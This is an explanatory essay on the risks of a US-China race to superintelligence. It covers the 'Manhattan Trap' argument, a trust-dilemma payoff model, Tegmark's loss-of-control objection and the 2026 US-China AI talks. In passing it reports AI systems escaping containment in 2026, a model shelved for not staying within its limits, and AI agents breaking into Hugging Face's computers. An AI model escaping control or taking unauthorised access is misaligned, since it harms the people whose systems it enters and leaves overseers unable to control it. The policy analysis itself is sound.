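*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues more broadly that a race is extremely dangerous if two assumptions behind calls for a national project are true. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and the second is that governments understand this and act rationally to survive.

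The first danger is war. A superintelligence with a decisive advantage would have to be able to defeat a country's nuclear deterrent, so China would reasonably see an American project as a threat to its existence. A limited attack on American data centres might look less risky than letting the project finish. Katzke and Futerman find only three conditions under which the United States could avoid a large risk of this:

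- China does not realise how important superintelligence is, in which case there is no race to win;
- the United States hides how close it is, which would be very hard given the size of the data centres;
- China thinks it might win, which means the race is so close that the United States has no time to spare for safety.

Espionage makes the problem worse. If Chinese spies can steal the project's work, the American lead disappears, but if they can't, China has a stronger reason to attack.

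The second danger is losing control of the AI. A decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump in capability, because gradual improvement would give other states time to keep up or intervene. A sudden jump would give researchers the least time to work out how to control the system. The third danger is that the few people in charge of a successful project would gain power over their own country as well as others. This is one of the main objections to a single national project.

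The argument about control seems to me the strongest of the three, because it depends least on guesses about what Chinese leaders would do. The argument about war is more doubtful. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which players who were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict, but players in a game don't risk their own cities. Governments that were behind have often preferred to catch up. The Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project early, and it responded with spying and a crash programme of its own rather than an attack, even while the United States had a monopoly on the bomb from 1945 to 1949.

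One can also avoid the argument's conclusion by rejecting its assumptions. If AI spreads gradually through the economy, as electricity did, a country that comes second may lose little. But that also removes most of the reason for a national project. A supporter would have to argue that the advantage of coming first is large enough to justify the project but too small to frighten a nuclear power into attacking.

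#### Trust and verification

People who think a race is unavoidable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a "trust dilemma", in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too.

Suppose two states each value mutual restraint at 10, a race between both at 1, racing alone at 2, and holding back while the other races at 0. If a state thinks the other will hold back with probability q, the expected value of restraint is 10q and that of racing is 2q + (1 − q). Restraint is better when q is more than 1/9, or about 11 percent. Very little trust is enough because racing alone is worth much less than mutual restraint.

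The result depends mostly on that last assumption. If racing alone is worth 9 instead of 2, a state needs to be more than 50 percent sure that the other won't race before it holds back itself. If racing alone is worth more than 10, the state will race even if it is certain that the other won't, and the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. An American official who was confident of controlling a superintelligence, and who thought the world would be better off under American leadership, might well put the value above 10.

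Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which a rational state would build superintelligence. In it, the United States believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it goes ahead, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so going ahead is the smaller risk. But if an agreement with inspections, even imperfect ones, brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent, holding back would be safer.

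They are optimistic about inspections because research on arms control suggests that it works best when inspectors can easily tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one, and when the technology is not yet integrated into the economy. They think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, because it would need the largest data centres and nobody would be using its product yet.

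This argument was more convincing in 2024 than it is now, because the largest data centres now also serve paying customers and a superintelligence project would no longer stand out by its size. The paper concedes in a note that spreading a training run over many sites, or finding more efficient methods, would make control harder.

Critics of restraint usually object that the more honest country would fall behind. An agreement could limit that risk by letting both countries keep their chips and researchers. If inspectors discovered a secret project after three months, the other side could restart its own work three months behind. That gap would be tolerable if progress were steady, but it might be decisive if AI systems were rapidly improving AI by then. An agreement is therefore safer if it begins well before either side is close to that point.

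In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest alone could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. Like Katzke and Futerman's conclusion, theirs depends on leaders believing that the danger applies to their own project as well as their rival's.

### Tegmark's objection

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, thinks nobody can win a race to AGI. When the US-China Commission recommended its programme in November 2024, he called such a race a "suicide race". He argued that a system better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at AI research, so it could improve and copy itself very quickly. In his view, whichever country built such a system first would lose control of it, because nobody knows how to control one.

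If he is right, the model in *Racing to the Precipice* is too optimistic. For example, if the best known precautions would work only half the time, a team with an enormous lead could use all of them and still have a 50 percent chance of disaster. The lead would help only if researchers used the extra time to discover better precautions.

Some Manhattan Project physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a senior figure in the project, later said that accepting Nazi rule would have been better than running that risk. The physicists calculated that the atmosphere would not burn. AI researchers have no comparable calculation to show that a superintelligence would do what its makers intended.

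Tegmark's claim is still stronger than the evidence. Nobody has shown that control is impossible, and researchers may find methods that work. The escapes of 2026 show that companies could not reliably contain much weaker systems, which is a bad sign for future ones but doesn't prove they can't be controlled. His objection is stronger against the programme the Commission recommended, which was "dedicated to racing", than against a project that would stop if its tests went badly.

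### Does China have such a project?

Public evidence suggests that China has no single programme to build AGI. The Chinese government wants to lead in AI. A national plan from 2017 aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and the state funds chip factories, laboratories and start-ups. But its "AI Plus" plan, published in August 2025, is mostly about using AI across the economy rather than building AGI. It calls for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030.

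Some Chinese companies want to build AGI, including DeepSeek, whose founder has said so openly. But several companies compete in China, as they do in the United States, and nobody has published good evidence that the Chinese government has merged them or pooled their chips.

China would also find a crash programme difficult. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 20 November 2026 that China was probably "many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He added that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can legally buy. Bessent was defending American export controls, so he had a reason to make them sound effective, but his estimate fits Epoch's finding that a large Huawei data centre had a small fraction of the capacity of the biggest American one.

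The contest involves more than chips. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In the model above, a follower in that position has the most reason to cut corners.

A secret Chinese project remains possible. It might rent chips in other countries instead of building one conspicuous data centre. On 16 November the US Commerce Department took steps to restrict such rentals. But as late as 1944, people also feared a German bomb because one was possible. Michael Kuiken of the US-China Commission recommended always assuming that a surprise is coming. A government that does this can never learn that its rival is not racing, because it will treat a lack of evidence as a sign of good secrecy.

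An American crash programme could also bring about the feared race with China. Chinese leaders now spend most of their effort on spreading AI through the economy, but they might decide that keeping this focus was too risky.

### The turn towards slowing down in 2026

In September 2026 some of the people in the race began to argue publicly for a slower pace. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and working towards global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to the evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026).

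This was a large change for Amodei. In an essay two years earlier, he had wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", a phrase Katzke and Futerman quote as an example of what would alarm China. But Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one part of his plan that a company can carry out without its competitors.

At the end of the month OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to release in October, because it did not reliably stay within its set limits in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, September 2026). Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, although Meta had delayed a model of its own over safety and security.

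Alexandr Wang, one of the three people who proposed MAIM, is now Meta's chief AI officer. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he published an essay on 22 November warning that people might lose control of superintelligence. He found it hard to imagine staying in control of a system a thousand times more capable than people in every field. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

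#### Talks between the United States and China

The two governments have started to talk, though about much less than a pause. The South China Morning Post (2026) reported in May that they would hold a formal dialogue on AI after President Trump's visit to Beijing. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, they agreed to continue the dialogue. The White House said the next meeting would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

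*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both governments. The United States calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China calls them the "AI Dialogue". Both governments describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and a channel for telling each other about dangerous incidents.

The channel could be useful even if the two countries keep competing. If an American company's AI agents broke into Chinese computers, as OpenAI's did into Hugging Face's, Chinese officials might mistake it for an attack by the US government. Under MAIM, that mistake could lead to retaliation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that unauthorised access by an AI agent was a likely reason to use the channel. He said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would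 have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI "under human control", while Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. The two governments still had to settle the details of the incident channel.

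Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without a person involved. VOA notes that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the meeting. Even a written agreement would do little about a race to superintelligence, since a government could keep a person in charge of every missile while building the most powerful AI it could. Bessent said the agreement would not affect competition between the two countries, and that American companies needed to keep their lead.

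Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. For the kind of restraint Katzke and Futerman have in mind, the two leaders would have to agree on a limit to AI development and a way to check compliance. Judging by the Cold War, this could take a long time, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, but did not sign their first treaty limiting long-range missiles until 1972.
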